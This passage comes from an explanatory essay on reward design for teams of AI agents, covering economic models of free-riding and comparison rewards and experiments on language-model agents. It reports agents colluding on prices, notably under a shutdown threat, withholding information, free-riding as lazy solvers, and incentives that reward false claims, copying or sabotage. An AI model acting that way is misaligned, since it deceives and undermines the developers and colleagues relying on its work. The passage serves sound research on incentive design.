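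How much agents free-ride depends on the model. Bolton and Harris found in 1999 that an agent may search longer in a group than alone if results arrive as a noisy stream of good and bad news. An encouraging result leads others to search, and the first agent can learn from what they find. This encouragement effect disappears in the model of Keller and colleagues because one success settles the question. It returns in Keller and Rady's *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, where the worse type of risky method also sometimes succeeds. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner and colleagues (2019) showed that efficient equilibria exist whenever payoffs include a continuous noisy component. These equilibria don't appear in the earlier papers because those assume that agents respond only to current beliefs about the method. Free-riding on exploration therefore isn't inevitable,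 but a developer shouldn't count on its agents finding these equilibria by themselves.

### How many contacts an agent should have

In *Experimentation in Networks*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024) combine uncertainty with a network. Their agents see their neighbours' successes but not their effort, and news spreads only when an agent that has heard of a success tries the method and succeeds too. An agent's incentive to continue is

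p × [x + y × r ÷ (r + b)] − c

where p is its belief that the method is good, x is the payoff from a success, y is the value of being able to use the method afterwards, c is the cost of trying and r is the discount rate. News arrives from neighbours at rate b. The more news an agent expects, the less it gains by making the discovery itself, so a higher b makes it stop sooner.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to agents with a starting belief of 70%, using the payoffs from one of the paper's examples (x = 4, y = 2, c = 3 and r = 0.5).

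| Network | Chance that the agents discover a good method | Expected gain per agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 57% | 0.39 |
| Very large group, all linked | 57% | 0.80 |
| Endless line | 100% | 0.80 |
| Very large star (outer agents) | 100% | 0.95 |
| Very large random network, moderate number of links | 100% | 1.20 |

When every agent is linked to every other, the group tries exactly as much in total as one agent would alone, so adding agents divides the effort and speeds up the search but doesn't make discovery more likely. When agents are linked in a line, each tries for about a fifth as long as it would alone, and with enough agents one of them is bound to succeed. But news of the success spreads so slowly that agents gain no more than in the fully linked group.

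Members of a random network do best when each agent has many contacts who still make up a tiny share of the group. In this example, the group is certain to find a good method as long as the number of contacts per agent is below about 3.2 times the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 22 contacts for 1,000 agents. The theorem describes the limit as the group grows, so the 22 is only a rough guide. With more contacts, the group may miss a good method even though its members still do about as well as they can. A developer that wants the discovery for later projects should therefore prefer a sparser network than a developer that cares only about how the present agents perform.

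Some evidence of this trade-off comes from the shale gas industry. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite work by Fetter and colleagues (2020), who found that when firms had to disclose the chemicals they used, they learned more from one another and innovated less.

Sparse communication may help even when nobody free-rides. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulated researchers who always test whichever method currently looks better and share their results with their contacts. Groups with few links settled on the better method more often than fully linked groups, but took longer. In a fully linked group, a run of unlucky results could persuade everyone to abandon the better method at once, and then nobody collected the data that would have corrected the mistake.

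*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) shows that sparse communication has an advantage mainly when the problem is hard because the methods are nearly equal, the samples are small or there are few researchers. On easier problems, full communication is about as reliable and much faster. Zollman showed in 2010 that researchers with stubborn initial beliefs can preserve the same variety, but that combining stubbornness with sparse communication does harm because the group takes too long to agree. Before cutting links between agents, a developer should check that the agents are giving up on good approaches too early.

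### Hiding a success and sharing the prize

The developer can also decide when agents learn of a success, and that decision affects which prize works best. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) considers a principal with a fixed prize who needs only one success and doesn't know whether success is possible. It shows that sharing the prize and keeping successes secret can together work better than giving the whole prize to the first agent that succeeds and announcing the success at once. Either change alone is harmful, because sharing makes success less rewarding and secrecy makes agents worry that somebody has already won.

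They explain the idea with two agents who can each search in two rounds. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of being feasible, a search in a feasible project succeeds 60% of the time, the prize is 100 and a search costs 9. In the table, both agents search in the first round. The table shows what an agent that failed can expect from searching again if its colleague would also search again after failing. Under the two public rules, the agent knows that its colleague failed too.

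| Prize | Successes announced at once | Successes hidden until the end |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed takes all | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| All who succeed share equally | 5.8 | 9.9 |

Only the hidden, shared prize covers the cost of 9. After two public failures, the agents see just a 14% chance that the project is feasible, so they stop. If results are hidden, an agent that failed thinks there is a 17% chance that its colleague succeeded. In that case the project must be feasible, and another search earns the agent 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average. This possibility keeps the agent searching even when its colleague has also failed, which is when the principal needs it to continue. If the first to succeed took the whole prize, a colleague's hidden success would make the agent's own search worthless, so hiding results would only discourage it. With a public, shared prize, the agents wouldn't both search in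 the first round, because an agent that expects its colleague to search gains 12.0 on average by waiting for the result, compared with 10.9 by searching at once.

Keeping successes hidden and sharing the prize raises the chance of success from 42% to 49%, compared with announcing the first success and paying the winner everything. The principal pays 100 under either scheme, so it prefers the hidden, shared prize whenever a success is worth more than 100 to it.

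In the full model, any number of agents search continuously until a deadline. If λ is the rate at which an agent succeeds in a feasible project and w is the prize, an agent that doesn't have to share expects to earn λw per hour of search. Halac and colleagues find the largest number n for which λw ÷ n still covers the hourly cost of searching. The best scheme is to share the prize equally and reveal nothing until n agents have succeeded, then announce that they have. They prove this for contests that treat agents alike, follow a fixed disclosure rule and never pay a later finder more than an earlier one.

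Suppose λw is 60. If an hour of search costs 35, an agent won't search if it would get only half the prize, so the principal should announce the first success and pay the winner everything. If an hour costs 9, an agent will search for a share of one sixth of the prize, but not one seventh. A principal with four agents should then hide every success until the deadline, and a principal with twenty should announce when six have succeeded.

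Hiding results can also make it worthwhile to employ more agents. In one example, the project has a 95% chance of being feasible, and a public contest succeeds 93.2% of the time regardless of how many agents take part. A hidden contest with three agents and a shared prize succeeds 94.8% of the time. With more than three agents, the smaller expected share of the prize starts to outweigh the benefit of adding agents.

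The scheme can work even if agents are free to tell each other about their successes. When a sixth of the prize is enough and there are only four agents, an agent that proved its success to the others would make them search harder and would probably end up with a smaller share, so it keeps quiet. But AI agents that work from the same files may reveal their successes unintentionally, and the scheme fails if they do.

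Hiding results has no advantage if everyone knows that the project is feasible, or if the agents' approaches are so different that one agent's failure is no evidence about another's chances. It also wastes effort, because agents keep searching after one has succeeded. In the two-round example, hiding results leads to extra searches that cost 12.6 on average and raise the chance of success by 6.7 percentage points. A developer that pays for the computing itself should want these searches only if a success is worth more than about 188.

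If the prize is a training score, such a developer can take the simpler option of raising it from 100 to 156. Both agents would then search again after two public failures, and they would stop as soon as one succeeded. Halac and colleagues note that Moroni (2015) found that full disclosure is best when the principal's budget is unlimited. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when a developer has a fixed sum to offer outside firms.

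### Bonuses, rewards for reuse and delayed sharing

The finder's bonus from the first example works only if the developer can recognise a discovery. At a bonus of 0.93, an agent is no better off searching than idling, so if there is any chance that the developer will accept a false claim, the agent does better to invent a result than to search. If the developer accepts 20% of false claims, the bonus must rise to 1.17 to make searching worthwhile again, and even then, agents whose searches fail will make false claims.

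The developer must also decide how to reward agents when several find the same answer. It could pay 0.93 to each finder, split 1.68 among them, or pay 3.88 only to a sole finder. The expected cost is 1.40 in every case, but the side effects differ. If every finder gets the full bonus, an agent may copy another agent's answer and claim to have found it independently. If only a sole finder gets paid, agents gain by obstructing one another. None of these bonuses rewards an agent for reporting that an approach doesn't work, although such a report could save the others a search.

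Rewarding reuse partly solves the problem of false or trivial discoveries, because the reward depends on whether other agents use the result. In the first example, suppose the finder earns a reward for each agent that uses its answer without having found it, and joint finders split the total. A reward of 0.53 per user is then enough to make all five agents search, and the total reward again averages 1.40. A finding that helps fifty agents automatically earns more than one that helps two, much as the reward for the centre of the star reflected the benefit to its neighbours.

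A reward based on reuse depends on how far a result spreads as well as how good it is. An agent with many contacts earns more for the same discovery than one with few, and agents may neglect difficult problems that matter to only one colleague. Two agents can also raise each other's rewards by using each other's results when they don't need them. Agents that pool their training experience may benefit from a discovery without any visible reuse to count.

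The third possibility is to delay sharing, so that an agent that finds the answer can use it before the others can. In the first example, all five agents search if the delay reduces the answer's value to the others by at least 12.3%. The developer doesn't have to give a bonus, but each agent that didn't find the answer loses 1.23 whenever another agent did. These losses total 3.26 on average, more than the 2.60 that the fifth search adds. The group ends up with 33.3, compared with 34.0 if the developer shares answers immediately and lets one agent free-ride.

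## Do links undermine rewards based on comparison between agents?

A prize for being the only finder makes each agent better off when its colleagues fail. Other rewards based on comparison have the same effect, but they are useful because comparing agents removes the effect of luck they share. If two agents write programs for the same customer, a vague request makes both worse. The difference between their results is then better evidence of effort than either result alone.

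### How much luck a comparison removes

Suppose each agent's result is its effort plus noise with variance σ², and the two agents' noise has correlation ρ. The developer rewards agent 1 for its own result minus b times agent 2's. The noise in this measure has variance

σ²(1 + b² − 2bρ)

The remaining variance is smallest when b equals ρ, which leaves σ²(1 − ρ²), or 36% of the original variance if ρ is 0.8. Subtracting the whole of the other agent's result (b = 1) leaves 40% if ρ is 0.8, but 140% if ρ is 0.3. At the lower value, the subtraction adds more variance from the other agent's own luck than it removes from the shared luck.

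Comparison works better with more colleagues. *Contracting in Peer Networks* (Kaniel and DeMarzo, 2021) derives the best comparison with the average of n colleagues. If ρ is 0.5, this comparison leaves 75% of the variance with one colleague and 60% with four. It always leaves at least 50%, because that part comes from the agent's own luck.

With less noise, the developer can offer stronger rewards to agents who dislike risk. *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh, 1991) gives the best rate as 1/(1 + rσ²(1 − ρ²)) with the effort costs used earlier. If rσ² is 1 and ρ is 0.8, comparison raises the rate from 0.50 to 0.74 and the developer's gain per agent from 0.25 to 0.37.

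Comparison can also save money when agents don't mind risk but the developer can't fine them. The next table applies formulas from Fleckinger and colleagues to two agents. Working costs each agent 1 and raises its chance of success from 40% to 80%. Shared luck raises the chance that both succeed and the chance that both fail by 4 percentage points each.

| Type of reward | When the agent gets it | Amount | Expected cost per agent |
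|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | It succeeds | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Comparison | It succeeds and the other fails | 12.50 | 1.50 |
| Tournament | It does better, or wins a coin toss after a tie | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Team | Both succeed | 3.13 | 2.13 |

The comparison bonus requires the least reward because a success is more impressive when the other agent has failed. The tournament requires the most here, but the developer only needs a ranking to use it. A developer who can tell which of two programs is better, but often mistakes two bad programs for two good ones, may therefore prefer the tournament, though in this example they would have to make that mistake more than 71% of the time.

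### What a link does to the comparison

Now suppose each unit of agent 1's effort also raises agent 2's result by κ. Comparison then penalises agent 1 for improving agent 2's result. If agent 1's reward rate is α, one more unit of effort earns it α(1 − bκ) instead of α. With b = 0.5 and κ = 0.4, the factor 1 − bκ is 0.8, so agent 1's incentive to work is a fifth weaker.

The developer can restore the incentive by raising the rate by 25%, but this raises the variance of the reward by 56%. If ρ is 0.5, the comparison cuts the variance to 75% of its original level and the higher rate then raises it to 117%, so the developer would do better not to compare the agents.

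A smaller b does less damage. For a given incentive to work, the variance is lowest when

b = (ρ − κ) ÷ (1 − ρκ)

In the example, b should be 0.125, which removes only about 1% of the variance. If κ is larger than ρ, the best b is negative, and the developer should reward agent 1 when agent 2 does well. So in this model, comparison is useful only if the shared luck is stronger than the link.

Whether links between agents undermine comparison-based rewards can be hard to judge from records of past work. Two agents' results may rise and fall together because some customers give clearer instructions, which is a reason to compare the agents, or because one agent's good work improves the other's, which is a reason not to. To tell these causes apart, a developer could change one agent's effort, for example through its token budget, and check whether the other's result changes.

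The problem is worse when an agent chooses separately whether to help its colleague. At a reward rate of 1 and b of 0.5, an agent that raises its colleague's result by one unit loses 0.5 in reward, even if helping takes no effort. It gains the same amount by lowering the colleague's result by one unit, so it may withhold information or even do damage.

Some language models withhold help even without rewards based on comparison. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave eight models tasks that required information held by other agents, and told them to maximise the group's success. Agents lost nothing by sending the information. Some models achieved about 80% of the best possible performance and others less than 20%, partly because agents withheld or delayed information. Ending rewards based on comparison therefore removes one reason to withhold help, but doesn't guarantee that agents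 will give it.

### Rewarding agents for helping

The obvious remedy is to give each agent a share of its colleague's result. This exposes the agent to more risk and lets the colleague free-ride on the help. But Itoh shows that sharing is worthwhile when the agents' luck is independent and the first bit of help is almost no burden to give. The colleague works less when it gets help, but the effort it drops was the most burdensome part.

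If the agents' luck is correlated, the developer has to choose between rewarding help and using comparison to reduce risk. The table shows the highest correlation at which rewarding help is better in Itoh's model when rσ² = 1.

| | Agents can interfere with each other | Developer can keep agents apart |
|---|---|---|
| Helping is as easy as the agent's own work | No limit | 0.78 |
| Helping costs four times as much | 0.50 | 0.24 |

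Keeping agents apart prevents sabotage, which makes comparison more attractive. When agents can interfere with each other and helping takes a lot of effort, the developer may still prefer comparison and accept some sabotage. For example, at a correlation of 0.8, the best scheme in the bottom row leads each agent to slightly damage the other's work.

When helping takes effort away from an agent's own task, as it does for an agent with a fixed token budget, a small reward for helping adds risk without producing any help, because the agent spends its next token wherever the reward is higher. Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, found that the principal wants either a clear division of labour or a substantial amount of teamwork. A developer who mainly rewards agents for their own results and adds a small bonus for helpfulness may therefore do worse than one who offers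 no bonus or one large enough to produce substantial teamwork.

### When agents coordinate

So far each agent has chosen its effort alone. If two agents can agree on how hard to work, comparison gives them a reason to both work less. Under the linear scheme with b at 0.8, an extra unit of one agent's effort raises that agent's reward by α but lowers the other's by 0.8α. Their combined reward rises by only 0.2α, so they would cut their effort by 80%.

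The comparison bonus of 12.50 is just as vulnerable. If both agents work, each has a 12% chance of being the only one to succeed and expects 0.50 after its effort cost. If both slack, each has a 20% chance of being the only one to succeed and expects 2.50 with no effort. A larger bonus would make slacking even more attractive.

Coordination can also help a developer who rewards agents for each other's results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990) studied agents who see each other's efforts and can make binding agreements about effort and pay. If two agents split the reward for each result equally, together they still gain the full reward from every unit of effort, and each bears less risk. For two agents who dislike risk equally, the table shows the variance that affects the developer's costs as a share of the variance under individual rewards.

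| Correlation of luck | Comparison, agents act alone | Shared rewards, agents coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 90% |

Coordination is therefore better for the developer when the correlation is below 0.5. Itoh adds that this holds only if the agents know something the developer doesn't. If they can't see each other's efforts, side deals only let them insure each other against bad results, and the developer never gains from that.

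Binding agreements are a strong assumption, but agents who work together repeatedly may not need them. *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) studies agents who see each other's efforts in every period. As in Winter's model, the threat to stop working if a colleague slacks makes a team reward cheaper. If the agents in the earlier example value the next period's rewards at 90% of this period's, the necessary team bonus falls from 3.13 to 2.16, and its expected cost from 2.13 to 1.47. That is slightly less than the comparison bonus's expected cost of 1.50, which repetition does not reduce. Repetition could even stop the comparison bonus from working, since agents this patient can also keep up an agreement to slack.

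Evidence from a fruit farm suggests that links between workers can undermine rewards based on comparison. Fleckinger and colleagues cite Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), who found that the average worker's productivity rose by 50% when the farm replaced these rewards with individual ones. Under the old rewards, workers had watched one another and held back.

### Collusion among language models

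Most experiments on collusion among language models involve markets, where each seller gains by undercutting the others but all gain if prices stay high. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices over many periods without exchanging messages. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, and usually its competitors' past prices. Prompts made some agents patient, by telling them to maximise profit over a long horizon, and others short-sighted.

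| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The agents kept prices high without a communication channel, as long as they could observe one another and gave weight to future rewards. Using models of different sizes didn't help buyers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also found that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion. Differences in patience or information did more to lower prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

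*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of communication between sellers. Five buyers and five sellers, all run by GPT-4.1, traded for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. The sellers could message one another in ten sessions but not in another ten.

With messages, the sellers' reasoning clearly showed more attempts to coordinate, and their asking prices were higher and closer together. The average trade price was 90.5, compared with 87.7 without messages, but the sellers' total profit was 451 instead of 613, apparently because high asking prices lost them sales. With only ten sessions in each condition, the uncertainty ranges overlap for both trade price and profit, so it isn't clear that messages helped the sellers collude successfully.

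Pressure had a larger effect. When a message from management threatened to shut down sellers with low profit margins, the average price rose to 96.3. Telling sellers that a monitor was reading their messages lowered the average price from 90.5 to 86.2, but when sellers were also under pressure, it was 96.2. A developer that sets strong rewards therefore shouldn't rely on a warning about monitoring to prevent collusion.

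*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two simulations in which agents with a message channel coordinated on high prices, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. In one, a leader emerged after some rounds and the others followed. In the other, the agents agreed on prices from the start.

These results apply only indirectly to a developer who compares its own agents. The sellers were instructed to pursue profits, whereas agents on a software project would have to work out that they could all earn more by doing less. The first two experiments also used models from 2025. Still, the conditions that kept prices high (few agents, long horizons and a clear view of one another) are common in teams of AI agents.

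### Agents who compare their pay

In Kaniel and DeMarzo's model, agents care about how their pay compares with that of the colleagues they are linked to. An agent feels worse off when a linked colleague earns more for a good result. This already works like a comparison reward, so the developer needs less comparison in the contract.

Suppose two agents' luck has a correlation of 0.5, and each agent cares as much about the gap between their pay as about its own pay. If the agents receive w₁ and w₂, agent 1 values the outcome at 2w₁ − w₂. If the developer pays each agent half a unit per unit of its own result, agent 1 values this at x₁ − 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two results. This is the best comparison at that correlation, so a weak individual reward has the effect of a strong comparison. If the agents cared more about the gap, the developer would have to pay each of them for the other's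 success to offset their envy.

Kaniel and DeMarzo prove that a single principal loses nothing from envy between agents when they watch one another equally, because it can choose contracts that restore the effort and profit it would have had without envy. If some agents' pay is more visible than others', the principal can even gain by shifting work and pay towards the less visible agents.

Several principals can't do as well as a single principal. When one raises its agents' pay, the others' agents feel underpaid, so the other principals have to pay more too. This "rat race" lowers profits and may lead agents to work harder than is efficient. Disclosing pay across firms is likely to make it worse.

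This applies most directly to people who run agents for outside firms. The evidence for the models themselves is mixed. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), each of eight language models divided points between itself and another model, then revised its choice after learning who was ahead. Envious behaviour appeared in only some cases, so a developer would have to test its own models before accounting for envy in a reward scheme.

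### Training that scores answers against a group

Even if a model has no interest in comparing itself with others, its training may do so. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for training language models to reason. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program checks each one. Each answer's training score is

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

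Subtracting the average reward removes the effect of the question's difficulty, which is the same for all the answers. If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, then after dividing by the standard deviation as well, the right answers score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

The eight samples normally can't see one another, so none can help or harm the rest. If they could, and the other seven copied the first one's answer, all eight would get the same reward. Each reward would equal the average, so every score would be zero. The model would learn nothing from the question, even if the answer was right and the first sample did excellent work to find it.

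Partial copying also destroys much of the signal. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, eight independent answers are all right or all wrong less than 1% of the time. If each of the other seven samples copies the first with a probability of 80%, the answers are all right or all wrong 48% of the time. A high correlation makes comparison more useful in the economic models because it comes from shared luck, but here it comes from shared work, so comparison subtracts what the developer wants to reward.

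The signal can vanish without copying when a question is too easy or too hard. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that 28% to 45% of training batches gave no signal. Across 245 training runs, the share of such batches early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studied agents that operate phone apps, found that groups with no signal tended to become more common as training went on.

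He and colleagues repair these groups by including invented rewards when they calculate the average and standard deviation. For example, if all eight answers are right, adding one invented reward of 0.5 gives each real answer a score of 0.35. This cut the share of batches without a signal to 11–18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. *BV-Blend* (2026) instead draws on the model's past results for the baseline. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews other methods, which replace uninformative groups with new samples or predict which questions to skip.

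Most of these repairs were not designed to deal with copying. With invented rewards or a historical baseline, the model can learn from eight identical right answers, but the sample that found the answer gets the same score as the seven that copied it. Training would encourage copying as much as searching. *RC-GRPO* (2026) comes closer to addressing the cause by asking for samples of different quality within each group, which makes identical answers less likely. But if the samples can read one another's answers, the simplest solution is to prevent this until all of them have finished.

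That isn't possible when the agents are supposed to work together. Suppose eight agents share messages, and one sends a tip that raises each of the others' chances of success by 10 percentage points. The group can then expect 0.7 more right answers, which raises its average reward by 0.0875 and lowers the sender's score by the same amount, before division by the standard deviation. Training would make such tips rarer. A misleading message that lowered the others' chances would raise the sender's score.

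A joint reward doesn't solve this if the developer still compares teammates, because they all receive the same reward and so score zero. The developer can instead have several separate teams attempt the same task and compare their joint results. With eight teams, a tip that adds 0.7 to one team's result raises that team's score by 0.61, again before the division. The comparison still removes the effect of the task's difficulty from the scores, and because the teams have no links to one another, none can gain by withholding help from a rival or copying its answer.

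## Does exchanging outputs change which rewards work best for AI agents?

If a developer compares whole teams, every agent in a team gets the same score, no matter how much of the work it did. How much this matters depends on what the links between the agents do. Most experiments on linked language models have changed only the links, not the rewards.

### How the layout changes results

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team. In the independent layout, agents work alone and a program combines their answers. In the central layout, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In the fully linked layout, every agent debates with every other agent. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave each team the same total work limit as a single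 agent. The table shows average success rates on five of the six benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Central | Fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web search | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Financial questions split easily, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In the planning tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while teams invented separate jobs for looking up the recipe and checking the inventory. Across all six benchmarks, the average gain from using a team was about zero. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about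 45% of the tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so there are now fewer tasks on which a single agent scores below that level.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in the independent layout, 7.8-fold in the fully linked one and 4.4-fold in the central one. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens that agents used. But judged by final answers, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

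*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a wrong claim spreads from agent to agent. In each round, an agent drops the error at rate δ and picks it up at rate β from each neighbour that holds it. While few agents hold the error, it grows each round by a factor of up to

1 − δ + βμ

where μ is the largest eigenvalue of the network table. Suppose δ is 0.3 and β is 0.2. For a designer, coder and tester in a line, μ is 1.41 and the factor is 0.98, so the error slowly dies out. If the designer and tester are linked too, μ is 2 and the factor is 1.1, so the error spreads.

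In the experiments, errors quickly reached most agents when messages ran through a hub. The central layout did well in Kim and colleagues' study, but there the coordinator checked the work it received. Such checking raises δ, whereas a hub that only relays messages gives errors a short path to every agent. Sparser links also help, up to a point. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors and still passed on useful information.

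*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tried to predict such effects from the network table, using a matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ of the same form as the one that gives equilibrium efforts in the economic models. Agents based on a small Qwen model tracked a changing situation over 12 steps in a chain, a star or a fully linked network. One measure derived from the matrix ranked the three layouts correctly for robustness to disturbance, but the largest eigenvalue ranked them in reverse order for accumulated error. Neither result is strong evidence, because a measure with no predictive power would rank three layouts correctly one time in six.

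### What agents send matters more than who is linked

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a decision. Each copy held some facts that the others lacked, and the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option. The paper compared each team with as many separate agents as could run on the same number of tokens, and counted the separate agents as successful if at least one of them was right.

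| What agents exchanged | Team was right | At least one separate agent was right |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, in two rounds of debate | 69% | 70% |
| Only the facts they alone held | 96% | 65% |

When agents debated, they passed on conclusions drawn from partial facts, and the other agents adopted those conclusions without learning the underlying facts. Agents that forwarded facts did about as well as a single agent that had the same budget and every fact from the start (94%). Messages didn't help when all four agents saw the same science question. Debating teams answered 90% of questions correctly, while for 95% of questions, at least one of the separate agents with the same budget was right.

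Agents can also change the network themselves. In another version, each agent could read only one message but could give its reading allowance to another agent. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read everything, and average accuracy rose from 50% to 68%. A hub that the researchers designed reached 86% with about half the tokens, because the self-organised teams used roughly two thirds of their tokens on negotiating and waiting. Smaller Qwen models and two models from other developers rarely or never formed hubs.

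These agents all had the same goal and received no training for the experiment. The results show that a link can help a great deal or do harm, but they don't show whether a developer should change the rewards because of it.

### Team rewards and individual rewards

To test the effect of rewards, He and colleagues trained agents based on a 4-billion-parameter model to find contradictions planted in software documentation. Agents could read and build on each other's posts, and the team submitted every distinct pair of passages that any agent had reported. The table shows how teams of four did on new documents after 40 training steps. F1 combines the other two columns into one score.

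| Reward | Planted contradictions found | Reported pairs that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Each agent's own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Team result | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Estimated contribution to the team result | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

The team performed worse when trained with individual rewards than with no training. He and colleagues explain this with the formula for F1, which is 2h ÷ (r + t) if a team reports r pairs, h of them correct, and t contradictions exist. Reporting one more pair raises the expected score only if the chance that the pair is correct exceeds half the current F1. Suppose the team's F1 is 40%, but one agent's reports alone would score 10%. The agent raises its own expected score by reporting any pair with more than a 5% chance of being correct, but lowers the team's if that chance is below 20%.

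The team reward penalizes wrong pairs by how much they actually hurt the team's results. But all four agents get the same score, so training can reinforce one agent's careless claims because the others did well. Estimating each agent's contribution gave the best results, and the section on credit assignment below explains the method. The four agents share one set of weights, so separately trained agents might respond differently.

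The form of the team reward matters as well. *s³* (2026) rewards every agent if at least one of them reaches the right answer:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

S is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A team that succeeds with half its tokens receives a reward of 0.875. Because the token penalty applies only to successes, a team can't gain by giving up early. Adding up the agents' individual results would make a larger team look better just for being larger. Averaging them would encourage each agent to solve the problem alone and then argue for its answer.

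Narrow rewards can do the most harm when no agent can finish the job without the others. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) reports a cooking game for two learning agents, in which a language model designed the rewards for intermediate steps. Teams learned the task when both chefs were rewarded for each step, but scores fell by more than 65 points, to 0.4, when only the chef who carried out the step was rewarded. A chef who hands over an ingredient needs a share of the reward for what the other chef does with it, just as, under the economic models, the designer would be paid for helping the coder.

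Other developers combine team and individual rewards. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a small individual reward to the team reward. In the simplest version, the individual reward depends only on whether an agent's output has a valid format. This teaches each agent to produce usable output without making it compete with the other agents.

### Lazy agents

When agents share a reward, one can learn to leave the work to its partner. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs in which a planner breaks a mathematics problem into steps and a solver does the calculations. The two take turns, share weights and receive one reward for the final answer. After training with an existing method called ReMA, the solver often returned a blank response or repeated the planner's text.

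To measure this, Zhang and colleagues hid one agent's message from the model and recorded how much the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect. As ReMA training went on, the effect of the solver's messages dropped almost to zero, and the pair's accuracy on a standard set of problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction not to give trivial responses raised accuracy only to 75.6%.

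The solver's reward did not penalize it for using tokens, so saving effort does not explain what looks like free-riding. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the training formula, a version of the group-relative scoring described in the preceding section. It divides the signal from each conversation by the number of turns. If two conversations both end in the right answer and earn a signal of 1, each turn gets 0.5 in a two-turn conversation and 0.2 in a five-turn one. Training therefore reinforces the short conversation more strongly. Conversations with a lazy solver tend to be short, so the formula in effect penalizes effort, which the developer did not intend.

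Zhang and colleagues say that the bias also favours the shorter of two failed conversations. Their formula implies the reverse, because dividing by fewer turns increases the penalty for a short failure. The incentive to be lazy must therefore come from successful conversations.

The repair removes the division, rewards messages that influence what comes next, and lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again. Influence is hard to judge from one conversation, so the method averages it over similar messages in different conversations. The table shows accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter model on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

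| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.6% |
| Pair, ReMA | 42.6% |
| Pair, full repair | 52.3% |
| Pair, repair that keeps the division | 47.9% |
| Pair, repair without the influence reward | 45.3% |
| Pair, repair without restarts | 50.6% |

The pair still did worse than a single agent when the division was removed but the influence reward wasn't added. Over seven sets of problems, the fully repaired pair averaged 58.4%, compared with 55.1% for a single agent and 52.0% for ReMA. But a misleading message can influence a partner's next step as much as a useful one, so the reward for the final answer has to be strong enough to make the useful one score higher.

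The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared rewards as an open problem, since an agent that says almost nothing gets the same credit as the rest. It also describes teams whose coordinator learns to send most of the work to one agent. A developer who sees a good team score should therefore check whether the team still does better than its busiest agent working alone.

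### Three ways to assign credit

Suppose the developer wants to know how much the designer, coder and tester each contributed to a program. With the coder alone, the program has a 30% chance of being accepted. Adding either the designer or the tester raises the chance to 60%, and adding both raises it to 90%. Without the coder, there is no program and the chance is zero.

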